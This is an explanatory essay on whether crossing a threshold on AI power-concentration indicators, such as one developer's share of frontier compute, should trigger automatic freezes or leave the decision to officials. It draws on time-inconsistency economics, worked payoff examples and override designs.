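# Automatic triggers versus official judgment in indicator-based policy

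## Indicators, thresholds and the degrees of automatic response

Indicator-based policy ties an official response to a published number. A bank supervisor, for example, makes banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast. A competition authority presumes that a merger is unlawful if market concentration afterwards would exceed a certain figure. The number, called an *indicator*, is published at intervals and stands for something harder to observe, such as excessive credit or concentrated power. The *threshold* is the value at which the response should happen. Economists, lawyers and officials have long argued about whether crossing the threshold should oblige officials to act or only inform their judgment.

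Artificial intelligence may concentrate power, and researchers have recently proposed indicators to measure this. Choosing between automatic triggers and official judgment is harder in this case, because the company or government whose power is being measured may also help decide the response.

### A rise from 28% to 41%

Suppose a monitoring body reports every quarter on frontier computing power, meaning the specialised chips that the leading AI companies use to build and run their most capable models. The threshold is 40% of the total for any one actor. The largest developer has 28% in one report and 41% in a later one. What should happen next?

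The starting value is close to a real one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the computing power used by five large American developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the unit of account. The five together come to about 6.13 million, so OpenAI's share is 28%.

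The rise is hypothetical but plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI kept quadrupling every year and the other four developers tripled, its share would pass 40% in a little under two years. This is not a forecast, since Anthropic was probably growing even faster. A single contract can also change shares suddenly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its rival xAI, which would raise Anthropic's share from 19% to 24% on the end-2025 totals.

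### The parts of a trigger

A threshold does nothing by itself. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that monitoring is not enough without trigger conditions, which may be quantitative or qualitative. A *trigger*, then, is a threshold together with a response and a person or body that declares the threshold met. Anyone who drafts one has six things to settle:

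- the indicator (share of which chips, and do rented ones count?)
- the threshold (40%, but does a single quarter above it suffice?)
- the body that declares it met (the monitor itself, a regulator, a court)
- the response
- the override, which is any act that stops the response, whether or not the rule provides for it
- the condition for ending the response

If the response in the 41% case is a freeze, the developer may not buy or rent any more chips. Drafters can easily neglect the ending condition, which matters a great deal here. If rivals triple their computing power every year while the developer's stays fixed, its share falls from 41% to 35% in about three months and to about 19% within a year. A freeze that ends at 35% is therefore brief, but one with no ending condition turns the market leader into a minor competitor. If the freeze both starts and stops at 40%, a developer near that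 threshold will move in and out of it from one quarter to the next, which is a reason to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold.

### Five degrees of binding

Indicator-based policies range from those in which officials read a report to those in which nobody can stop a freeze. This range could be divided in many ways, but five degrees are enough to tell the main designs apart.

1. *Information only.* The monitor publishes the figure, and nobody has a duty to do anything further. At 41% journalists write about it, a legislator perhaps calls a hearing, and the regulator may or may not use whatever powers it already has. If everyone stays quiet, the developer goes on buying chips.
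2. *Comply or explain.* The regulator must either impose the freeze or state publicly why not. It might say that the whole rise comes from one rental contract that runs out in the spring. A poor explanation may still satisfy the duty, but critics can quote it. A regulator that stays silent breaks the law.
3. *Rebuttable presumption.* Officials must treat the 41% as showing that the developer holds too much power, and the freeze follows unless the developer produces enough evidence against that conclusion. It might show, for instance, that it uses most of its chips to serve customers who could move to a rival next week. Somebody still has to judge the evidence, but the burden of producing it has moved to the developer, and a developer that offers none gets the freeze.
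4. *Automatic with override.* The freeze begins on a date that the rule sets, and nobody first inquires whether this particular developer is dangerous. A body that the rule names, say the legislature by majority vote, can stop it. If the vote never takes place, the freeze stands.
5. *Automatic without override.* The freeze begins, and the rule gives nobody the power to lift it until the share has fallen to the exit level.

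The designs on the list differ mostly in who has to act. Under information only, supporters of a freeze must win a political fight to get one. Under an automatic trigger with an override, opponents must win a political fight to stop it. If neither side can assemble a majority, the same 41% produces no freeze under the first design and a full freeze under the second, even with legislators' views unchanged.

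The rule in the last degree permits no override, but a determined government may override it anyway. A legislature can repeal the statute, a regulator can decline to enforce it, and a monitor under pressure can recalculate the share as 39%. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the same worry about safeguards in general, that power-seeking people in authority might remove them once they become inconvenient.

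### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "automatic rules" often mix up three questions that can be answered independently: whether the threshold is a number, whether the rule fixes the response in advance, and whether anyone may stop the response.

A statute can set a numerical threshold but leave the response open, for example by providing that at 40% the regulator "shall take appropriate measures". It can also fix the response without using a number, for example by providing that the freeze begins if a developer conceals a large training run from the monitor. Existing policies combine thresholds and responses in different ways. The credit-to-GDP gap, a benchmark for bank capital, comes with a formula that officials may depart from, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, supports a presumption that merging companies may rebut.

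Confusing how a threshold is defined with whether the response is automatic leads to bad objections. Someone who thinks that no number can measure power has an argument against numeric thresholds, but not against automatic responses, since a qualitative finding can also trigger one. Someone who fears that officials will have no discretion when the time comes may ask for a vaguer threshold, but an explicit override would give officials the same freedom openly. With a vague threshold, a regulator who wants to spare the developer can simply never declare the threshold met, and nobody can tell when she made that decision.

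### What AI power concentration means

*AI power concentration* is the use of AI to gather economic, political or coercive power in few hands. Large projects and companies have so far needed many people, who had to be persuaded that the work was at least tolerable. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. If AI systems could do such work, a small group could operate on this scale without those workers or their consent. The group could use AI to seize control of existing institutions (in the extreme form, through an AI-enabled coup), grow so rich that those institutions stop mattering, or weaken other people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it.

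Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer the most usable definition. They start from power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, which they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Extreme AI-driven power concentration is then a scenario with three components:

- *Acquisition.* AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). The cause may be unequal access to the best models, unequal access to chips and data centres, or some other asset that AI makes more valuable, such as a state's security services.
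- *Disempowerment.* The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely. Holding the power is not sufficient.
- *Entrenchment.* The disempowerment becomes part of the structure of society, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A leader may no longer need generals and senior officials who could turn on him, for example, or citizens may no longer have labour worth withholding.

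The 41% in the hypothetical case concerns only acquisition, and only one route to it. The indicator can raise a false alarm, since a developer with 41% of the chips might face determined competitors, obey the courts and disempower nobody. It can also miss a real danger, such as a government that might use 5% of the chips to run a police state. A trigger that waited for evidence of all three components would come too late, because a response no longer works once the last is present. A useful trigger has to respond early in the sequence, to acquisition or the beginnings of disempowerment, and its designers have to accept some false alarms.

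People disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. 80,000 Hours ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems, but concedes that power might stay dispersed by default, because AI may turn out less capable than many expect or because people who hold power today will defend it. It also grants that a developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. A remedy can also shift power without dispersing it. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, which is a reason to ask who administers the freeze in the 41% case.

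### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most developed proposal for measuring this is *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), which describes a composite indicator of how AI changes the distribution of power among those who build, govern, study and live with it.

The design follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relation between two actors and not as a stock that one actor holds. For each pair, A and B, the index would record six things:

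power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Bases are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or chips. Means are the ways A uses them, such as funding research or passing a law. Scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and degree is how far A can change the probability of each. The two costs are what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to go along with it. The proposal begins with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These make twelve ordered pairs with six entries each, or seventy-two entries in total, and splitting the technology sector into individual companies would add more. A developer's share of computing power would be part of a single entry, the bases.

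Kim and colleagues hope that policymakers will use the index somewhat as American antitrust officials use the HHI. The comparison is awkward because the HHI is a single number, on which officials can set a threshold, while the proposed index is a profile in many dimensions. Its designers caution that these dimensions may not be commensurable and that reducing power to one number is a familiar mistake. They also decline to name an ideal balance of power, reasoning sensibly that governments, for instance, should have more power than others to regulate. These choices are defensible as measurement, but they leave no single value on which to set a threshold. As proposed, the index could be used only to inform policymakers, or perhaps to trigger a duty to comment on changes. Any stronger trigger would require someone to choose a component or a set of weights and then set a threshold.

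### Which indicators exist

The index does not yet exist as a data series. The proposal covers the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building composite indicators. It leaves the choice of indicators and data sources to later rounds of expert consultation.

Published series do exist for computing power. Epoch AI maintains one on use and another on ownership, and their results differ greatly. The series on use covers the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. So far it includes only American developers, although Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) places the leading Chinese laboratories within its scope in principle. The ownership series, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, leaves out chips smuggled into China, and has a sizeable "Other" category. Epoch AI calculates that, by this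 measure, the five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

A statutory threshold of "40% of computing power" is ambiguous unless the statute specifies the total being measured, whether use or ownership counts, and which part of the supply chain it covers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 28% of the computing power used by the five developers but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only 10% to 15% of all the AI computing power operating in the world. It owned very little of the hardware. Companies further up the supply chain would already have crossed a 40% threshold. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia at 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

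The monitor still has choices to make after the drafter has chosen a denominator. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and whether that computing power belongs in OpenAI's total is debatable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves it out but says that it might increase the total by as much as a quarter. Adding the full quarter would move OpenAI's share from 28% to 33% with no change in who holds the chips, and in the hypothetical case a difference of one percentage point decides whether there is a freeze. The same document bases its end-2025 figure for Anthropic chiefly on a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch flags the possible bias and widens its error range to allow for it. That is reasonable for research, but a developer facing a freeze would surely contest the figure.

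Fewer indicators exist for the other things one might want to watch. AI's contribution to AI research matters because a developer whose systems improve their own successors could pull ahead of everyone else. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still listed standardised indicators of this contribution as something to build, for instance the share of research-engineering tasks that AI agents complete. A company's own figure is not a substitute if nobody can compare it with a rival's. For disempowerment and entrenchment, general measures such as the V-Dem dataset track how democratic each country is, but no published series appears to isolate AI's role.

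## Time inconsistency: why a promise to act may not be kept

A regulator may have a reliable indicator, a clear threshold and an announced response, and still decline to act when the indicator crosses the threshold. Economists call one cause of this *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the planner announces it but she will prefer to abandon it when it is time to carry it out. Anyone whose behaviour she hopes to change can predict this, so her announcement has little effect. This is a leading argument for binding officials to a rule, and it applies even to officials who are honest and well informed.

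### Houses on a flood plain

The argument comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and their first example is a flood plain. Society would be best off with no houses there, because protecting them takes costly dams and levees. But once people live there, building the dams is better than letting them drown. Even if the government announces that it will never build any, people expect it to protect them if enough of them move in. They therefore build their houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

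The argument needs five premises:

1. Society has an agreed goal, and the goal does not change.
2. Officials sincerely pursue it and know what their actions will do.
3. People make decisions that are costly to undo, such as building a house, before officials respond.
4. People anticipate how officials will respond.
5. Officials have discretion, so they choose whatever is best given what people have already done.

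Nobody in this example is corrupt or mistaken. Kydland and Prescott insist that the official considers the whole future each time she decides, so she is not short-sighted either. But once the houses are standing, she has no reason to consider how expectations of her choice led people to build them. The fourth premise requires only that people have some idea of how officials react to circumstances, not that they predict policy perfectly.

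Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that people who share society's goal would still build only if private decisions affect others. A householder gets the whole benefit of his house but pays only a tiny part of the cost of the dam.

Kydland and Prescott also prove the point for a general problem with two periods. The best plan satisfies this condition:

(effect of later policy on welfare, taking earlier decisions as given) + (effect of later policy on earlier decisions) × (effect of earlier decisions on welfare) = 0

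An official with discretion sets only the first part to zero, because the earlier decisions have already been made when she chooses. Her policy is therefore the best one only if the second part is also zero, for example because nobody's earlier decision depended on what she would do.

Kydland and Prescott's argument changed an older debate about whether policy should follow fixed rules. Milton Friedman had argued for a fixed rule on the growth of the money supply, partly because central bankers who tried to steady the economy could easily destabilise it. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, identifies the weakness in that position. If a rule works well, an official with discretion can follow it and remain free to depart from it later. Kydland and Prescott answer that this freedom changes what people do before the official acts.

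A rule in this sense can still respond to events. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, retell the flood story with disaster relief in place of dams, and contrast a rule of "no relief, ever" with one that pays each victim 10% of the value of the damaged property. Both rules fix the response in advance. Buol and Vaughan also apply the argument to a numerical threshold. Suppose bank supervisors say they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5% of its assets. Closing a bank is expensive, so when a bank's capital falls to 4%, supervisors would rather leave it open. Bankers who foresee this let their capital run down. A trigger that forced supervisors to act would give bankers a reason to keep it up.

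### The inflation version

Kydland and Prescott's main application was monetary policy. Employers and workers agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, labour is cheaper than anyone planned, and unemployment falls for a while. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed this into a model that economists still use. With convenient numbers, the loss that the central bank wants to minimise is

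L = ½π² − 2(π − πe)

where π is inflation in per cent and πe is the inflation that people expect. The first term is the harm that inflation does, which grows with its square. The second is the gain from surprising people.

The bank chooses π after people have settled their wages, so it takes πe as given. One more point of inflation adds π to the harm and 2 to the gain. The bank therefore raises inflation until π = 2, whatever people expect.

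| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unexpected restraint | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The bank would most like the surprise, but people who understand its goals will not expect zero inflation. They expect 2% and get 2%, so the economy has the inflation without the extra jobs. A bank that had to deliver zero inflation would do better. Barro (1984) observes in *Rules versus Discretion* that an enforced rule lowers average inflation, and that the average surprise is zero under both a rule and discretion.

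The last row shows why the bank cannot solve the problem by delivering zero inflation for one year. If people have already agreed wages expecting 2% inflation, zero inflation makes labour more expensive than employers planned, and people lose their jobs. The bank has to change expectations first, which a promise alone will not do.

### A concentration game

The same reasoning applies to a threshold for concentrated power. An official announces that she will freeze the growth of any firm that crosses the threshold, the firm decides whether to cross, and the official then decides whether to carry out the freeze. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

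| Outcome | Official | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays below | 0 | 0 |
| Firm crosses, official tolerates it | −3 | 2 |
| Firm crosses, official stops it | −4 | −1 |

Stopping the firm could plausibly be worse for the official than tolerating it. When the report shows the developer at 41%, its chips are already running, just as the houses on the flood plain were already built, and its customers depend on them. A freeze might interrupt services and start a long court case, and it would not undo the purchases.

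Under discretion, once the firm has crossed, the official tolerates it because that gives her −3, while a freeze would give her −4. The firm foresees this and crosses, since crossing gives it 2 and staying below gives it 0. If a binding trigger obliges the official to impose the freeze, crossing would give the firm −1, so it stays below. She then gets 0 and never has to impose the freeze she would have regretted.

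Some firms will cross anyway, through miscalculation or because they value size more than the payoffs in the table imply. The official must then accept −4, where discretion would have given her −3. If the trigger deters a fraction *d* of the firms that would otherwise have crossed, its average result per firm is −4(1 − *d*), compared with −3 under discretion. The official therefore does better with the trigger only if *d* is greater than one quarter.

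Deterrence in turn depends on *credibility*, or how strongly those affected expect the announced response to follow. If the firm thinks the freeze will follow with probability *p*, its expected payoff from crossing is 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, which is negative only when *p* exceeds two thirds. A trigger that firms expect to take effect half the time therefore deters none of them, and the official bears the extra loss whenever it takes effect.

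This problem depends on the official preferring −3 to −4. If she valued a dominant firm at −10, she would impose the freeze without any rule, and the firm would know it. People who regard concentrated power as the gravest danger therefore have little reason to fear time inconsistency in officials who agree with them, and more reason to fear it in officials who find each crossing regrettable but tolerable.

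The order of moves also matters. Kydland and Prescott note that houses go up on the flood plain "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them. The equivalent of that law here is a rule requiring a firm to ask permission before buying the chips that would take it over the threshold. An official who decides at that point compares 0 for refusing with −3 for allowing the purchase, so she refuses without needing a binding trigger. Prior permission works only when someone can foresee the crossing.

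### Other reasons for failing to act

Officials also fail to act for reasons that have nothing to do with time inconsistency, and these call for different remedies.

A captured official serves the firm she is supposed to regulate. She would tolerate the crossing even if stopping it had little downside. Replacing her with an honest official would solve the problem, whereas in the flood-plain example a replacement would build the same dams. Stokey distinguishes capture from time inconsistency, and suspects that incompetence and pressure from interest groups cause more of the biggest policy blunders than time inconsistency does. She offers a separate argument for rules that covers such officials. In her model, households decide whether to invest, and are then taxed by a government that is randomly either far-sighted or short-sighted. A cap on the tax on capital takes some useful flexibility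 from the far-sighted government but stops the short-sighted one from taking so much that nobody invests. In her numerical example, the cap is better once the chance of a short-sighted government exceeds 40%. Such a rule protects against bad officials, so its value depends on how common they are.

Inattention is easier to fix than time inconsistency. An official who has not read the quarterly report needs a reminder or a duty to comment on it. Neither would solve the problem in the concentration game, where the official read the report the day it came out and did her calculations correctly.

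A justified change of mind is the hardest case to distinguish from time inconsistency. Fischer defines the inconsistency as arising even though no new information has appeared since the official made the plan. Suppose the 41% turns out to come from a rental contract that ends in the spring. An official who then holds off on the freeze is responding to new information, and her decision is consistent with the plan's purpose. But an official who wants to avoid a painful freeze will look for new information and usually find some. One test is whether she would have written the exception into the original plan. If so, drafters who foresee the case can put it in an escape clause, a provision that suspends a rule under stated conditions. Fischer therefore considers the ability to describe future contingencies important in choosing between law and discretion.

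### Whether reputation is enough

The inflation game above lasts for one year, but central banks set policy year after year, and a bank that springs a surprise today may find that nobody believes it tomorrow. Barro and Gordon show that this can partly substitute for a formal rule. Suppose that after a surprise people expect 2% inflation for one year and then trust the bank again. Let β be the weight that the bank gives to next year's loss relative to this year's. With the loss function above, the lowest inflation that the bank can credibly promise is

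π = 2(1 − β)/(1 + β)

A patient bank with β = 0.9 can hold inflation down to about 0.1%. With β = 0.5 it can only reach about 0.7%, and a bank that gives next year no weight (β = 0) ends up with 2%. If people never trust the bank again after surprise inflation, the bank gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year, so it can keep inflation at zero whenever β is at least 0.5.

Some historical evidence supports this objection. Fischer observed in 1988 that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low with discretionary powers, and that governments pass up many chances to break their promises, for instance by imposing surprise taxes on wealth. At the time of Stokey's review, the economist Lars Svensson wrote in a published comment that the problem of average inflation bias "seems to be gone".

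Reputation has theoretical limits, though. In another comment on Stokey, Peter Ireland shows that the conditions that make zero inflation sustainable also sustain every rate between zero and the discretionary one, and the model doesn't show how to reach the best of them. Fischer adds that in the simplest models reputation works only if the game has no known end. In the final round the bank has no future trust to protect, so it inflates. People expect that, so the bank has no trust to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Models in which people are unsure what type of official they face avoid this problem.

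In the concentration game, the value of a reputation for firmness would give the official a strong reason to act if new firms kept approaching the threshold. Stopping the first firm would add 1 to her losses, and deterring each later one would reduce them by 3, so she would stop the first as long as she gave each case at least a quarter of the weight of the one before. But in an industry with a handful of leading developers, only one firm may cross the threshold during an official's career. If that firm can then entrench itself, there may be no later case in which a reputation for firmness would help.

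### Who holds the official to the rule?

A binding trigger needs someone to enforce it. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) raised this problem with proposed contracts under which a government would penalise its central bank for inflation. The government also gains from surprise inflation, so it has a motive to leave the contract unenforced. McCallum argues that such contracts "merely relocate" the inconsistency. The same problem arises if a legislature can suspend the freeze and has the official's payoffs. It would suspend the freeze because it prefers −3 to −4. The firm foresees this and crosses.

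*Time Consistency*, a primer from the economics blog Money and Banking, argues that a law against bank bailouts would not restrain large banks, because legislators facing a financial collapse would repeal it. In 2008, the US Congress did pass a new law to rescue banks. An actor that writes its own rule can drop it even more easily, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development.

The objection is right that no rule enforces itself, but moving the decision can still help if the new decision-maker would lose more by giving way. Fischer had already described law in similar terms: society chooses how hard a policy should be to change, with ordinary discretion the easiest to change and constitutional provisions the hardest. In the concentration game, the freeze stands if the legislature's penalty for suspending it is greater than 1, whether in time, votes or public embarrassment. A breakable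 trigger can therefore hold, provided the penalty for breaking it exceeds what the official or legislature would gain.

Policymakers can also make a promise easier to keep by reducing the harm that keeping it would do. Money and Banking recommends large capital cushions for banks and an orderly way of winding up those that fail, so that refusing a bailout no longer means an economic disaster. Svensson similarly favours the explanation that inflation fell because central banks stopped aiming for more output than the economy could sustain, which removed the temptation to create surprise inflation. If a milder freeze meant a loss of 2 for the official instead of 4, she would choose to impose it, and it would deter the firm as long as being stopped still left the firm worse off than staying below the threshold.

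Stokey also argues that a government can build and keep a reputation more easily when outsiders see at once whether it has kept its word. She compares a central bank that promises a fixed exchange rate with one that promises a certain growth of the money supply. Anyone can check the exchange rate, but in her model the public does not observe money growth and has to infer it from inflation. Because inflation also moves for other reasons, people sometimes lose faith in a bank that has done nothing wrong. A fixed exchange rate can therefore be the better choice even if it controls inflation somewhat less closely. Svensson extends this reasoning to rules, noting that the ideal rule is usually too complex for outsiders to verify, while a simple one could be verifiable. By this reasoning, a promise to "freeze at 40%" is easier to check than a promise to "take appropriate measures".

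This only partly answers McCallum, because monitoring exposes a breach without preventing it. Argentina's peg to the dollar was about as easy to check as a rule can be, and Stokey herself cited it as a rule that the government had been unable to maintain. The measure that outsiders can check most easily may also be only loosely connected to the real goal. For example, a monitor can count a developer's chips far more easily than it can measure the developer's power.

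### Firms that the response does not deter

Binding the official is useful only if the firm would change its behaviour to avoid the response. This follows from Kydland and Prescott's condition that discretion does no harm if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions. If a firm in the concentration game got 1 instead of −1 when the official stopped it, it would cross whether or not she was bound to act, and binding her would only lower her payoff from −3 to −4.

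A freeze that lets the developer keep everything it has already bought could have this effect, because the developer would rush to buy as much as possible before the report came out. A firm's share of computing power can also pass 40% without any decision by the firm, for instance when a rival goes bankrupt. In either case the official does better with discretion, unless the freeze does more good than harm.

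## When a binding rule does better than judgment, and when it does worse

Another argument for discretion is that officials know things at the time of decision that the drafters of a rule could not have foreseen. When the report shows a developer at 41%, an official may know that it has just agreed to sell a third of its chips, or that its main rival runs far more than the monitor counted. Halac and Yared, two economists who study fiscal rules, similarly argue that a constitution limiting government spending cannot spell out a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best.

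Kydland and Prescott's argument that discretion changes what people do before officials act still applies. Plosser (2016), in *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, gives the example of patents. Once a new drug exists, letting anyone make it would lower its price, but companies that expect a government to allow this will develop fewer drugs.

The case for a binding rule is strongest where officials learn little after making a promise. A government that grants a drug patent, for example, knows from the start that it will later want cheaper drugs. Where officials learn a lot, a binding rule stops them from using what they learn. How much freedom they should have therefore depends on how strongly they are tempted to break the promise and how much information they have that outsiders can't check. If outsiders could check that information, drafters could make the rule depend on it.

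### A cap with freedom below it

One solution is to limit an official's choices on one side only. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) model a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend, and then apply their results to governments. Suppose only the government observes θ, society's need for public spending in a given year. The government is biased towards spending, so it acts as if the need were θ/β, where β is less than 1. With β = 0.8, it treats every need as 25% greater than it is.

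Under a condition on how needs vary, the best constitution is a simple cap. The government spends as it likes up to the cap and may never exceed it. The cap equals what the government would choose to spend when the need is θp, where

θp/β = the average of θ over all cases in which θ is at least θp

The left side is the need that the government acts on when it just reaches the cap, and the right side is the average true need when the cap binds. The cap therefore allows the right amount on average in those cases, but too little in the most urgent ones.

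Suppose the need for spending, θ, is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. The government is free to choose in 73% of cases when β = 0.9, in half of them when β = 0.8, and never when β is 0.5 or below. A cap makes sense even for a mild bias, because at the top of the range the government wants to spend more than any possible need would justify. With β = 0.8, for example, a government facing a need above 1.2 wants to spend more than citizens would want at the greatest possible need, 1.5.

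Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank that knows more than the public about the economy. Society should legislate a maximum inflation rate, so that

inflation = the lower of the cap and the rate the bank would choose

If a central bank would choose 1% inflation in a calm year and 5% in a crisis, a 3% cap leaves the calm-year choice unchanged and limits inflation to 3% in the crisis. The cap should be tighter when time inconsistency is worse, and in severe cases the bank should have no discretion.

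These results depend on the details of the models. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*, study a later model of the kind many central banks use, and in it the bank keeps some discretion in the long run. Orphanides (1999), then at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that under some assumptions discretion is better until inflation passes a threshold, after which a rule is best. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two results of Amador and colleagues and show that the best arrangement may include "money burning", or deliberately wasting resources to make an option less tempting. The general lesson that a biased official should have limited freedom is better supported than any particular form of the limit.

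The bound also has to limit the official in the direction of her bias. If an official is too tolerant of large developers, a statute could set the largest share she may permit and leave her free to be stricter. That statute would not restrain a government eager to control AI companies, which would need a limit on the strongest measure it may take.

### Exceptions at a price

A cap works poorly in extreme emergencies because it allows no exceptions. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed allowing exceptions but penalizing them. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and it can overrule the banker only by accepting a penalty, *c*.

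The inflation game above gives a simplified version. The rule there was zero inflation, and one point of surprise inflation was worth 2. In a bad year, when jobs are scarcer, let it be worth 2 + *z*. Overriding the rule then pays only if

½(2 + z)² > c

In an ordinary year *z* is 0 and the left side is 2, so any cost above 2 prevents an override. With a cost of 8, the government overrides only when *z* is above 2, that is, when surprise inflation is worth more than twice its usual value. The best cost in Lohmann's model is above zero, because a zero cost would restore full discretion, but low enough that the government can still respond to a disaster. The banker also anticipates an override and gives way just enough to avoid it, so the option to override can change policy even if nobody ever uses it. For instance, a regulator might soften a freeze because she expects the legislature to stop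 a harsher one.

Lohmann's cost works without anyone checking the facts, but a rule can instead grant exceptions only after an inspection. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a rule under which an official may choose anything up to a threshold, or request an audit that reveals the true need and then take the action that fits it. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best rule. It also deters officials with ordinary needs from claiming an emergency, because an audit would expose them. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, similarly describe world trade rules as letting a government set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but requiring it to verify its circumstances before going above it.

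When audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middling requests and let officials with the greatest needs overspend without an audit. But the rule's author would then have to keep promises she would later prefer to break. If she cannot commit to doing so, the threshold with an audited exception is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

Both designs assume that the official cannot simply ignore the rule. Halac and Yared (2022) drop this assumption for a government that can always break a deficit limit and faces only a penalty, which is limited in size and hurts society as well. The best penalty is all or nothing:

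penalty = 0 within the limit, and the maximum possible beyond it

If penalties are weak, the best limit may be one that the government breaks when its need is greatest. A limit loose enough that the government never broke it would hardly restrain it in ordinary years. On this reasoning, a legislature that suspends a freeze would face the full penalty even for a short suspension.

### The cost of each design

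An example shows how much an override can help. Suppose that when a developer crosses the threshold, the danger is real in 60% of cases. Acting needlessly causes a loss of 10, and failing to act on a real danger causes a loss of 20. These numbers are invented and cover only what happens after a crossing.

An automatic trigger imposes the freeze in every case, whether or not the danger is real. A well-informed but reluctant official recognises every real danger and never imposes the freeze needlessly, but imposes it in only half the real cases. Under the third design, the freeze starts automatically and a separate body can stop it, to its own detriment. That body stops the freeze in 80% of harmless cases and 10% of real ones.

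| Design | Loss from needless action | Loss from missed danger | Average loss per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reluctant official | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Trigger with costly override | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

The official does worst, even though she has perfect information, because she doesn't always act on it. If she did, she would lose nothing and no rule could beat her. When the danger is real in 60% of threshold crossings, the automatic trigger beats her only if she fails to act on more than a third of the real dangers.

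The result also depends on the 60%, which reflects how reliable the indicator is. If danger is real in a fraction *q* of crossings, the automatic trigger loses 10(1 − *q*) and this official loses 10*q*, so the trigger is better only when danger is real in more than half of crossings.

The trigger with an override loses an average of 2 at every value of *q*. In harmless cases it imposes a needless freeze 20% of the time, losing 10 each time, and in dangerous cases it misses the danger 10% of the time, losing 20 each time. It therefore beats the official when *q* is above 20% and the automatic trigger when *q* is below 80%. The range in which it beats both is wide, which is useful when nobody has enough past crossings to estimate *q*.

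Each override may itself impose a loss on society, for example by taking up the legislature's time. At *q* = 60% the body uses the override in 38% of crossings, so the design still does better than the automatic trigger if the loss per override is less than about 5.

Deterrence complicates the comparison because a binding trigger changes which firms cross the threshold. If it discourages firms that want to dominate, the remaining crossings will mostly be accidents, such as those caused by a rival's bankruptcy, and *q* will fall. Critics could then cite the needless freezes as proof that the trigger was a mistake, even though it had prevented the dangerous crossings.

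### Who holds the override

The power to override a freeze helps only if the body that holds it mostly stops unnecessary freezes. That body must be able to tell harmless cases from dangerous ones, and it must gain more from stopping an unnecessary freeze than a justified one. Most importantly, whoever can override a freeze must not be the one it restrains.

In Lohmann's model, the government is tempted by surprise inflation, but the temptation is the same size every year. A fixed penalty for overrides can therefore cancel it and leave only the overrides that a large shock justifies. A developer trying to entrench itself loses most from a freeze when the danger is real, because that is when it has the most power to gain. Raising the penalty would then discourage the developer's overrides in the harmless cases first.

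If the developer controls the override, it will stop every freeze. With danger real in 60% of crossings, the average loss is 12, three times that of the automatic trigger. Suppose the developer has only some chance, *r*, of controlling the body that decides. The average loss is then

2(1 − r) + 12r = 2 + 10r

This is more than 4 when *r* is above 20%, so it is better to have no override if there is more than a one in five chance that the developer controls it. Control can be informal. For example, a developer could fund the campaigns of a legislative majority, or the actor being measured could be a government whose party holds that majority.

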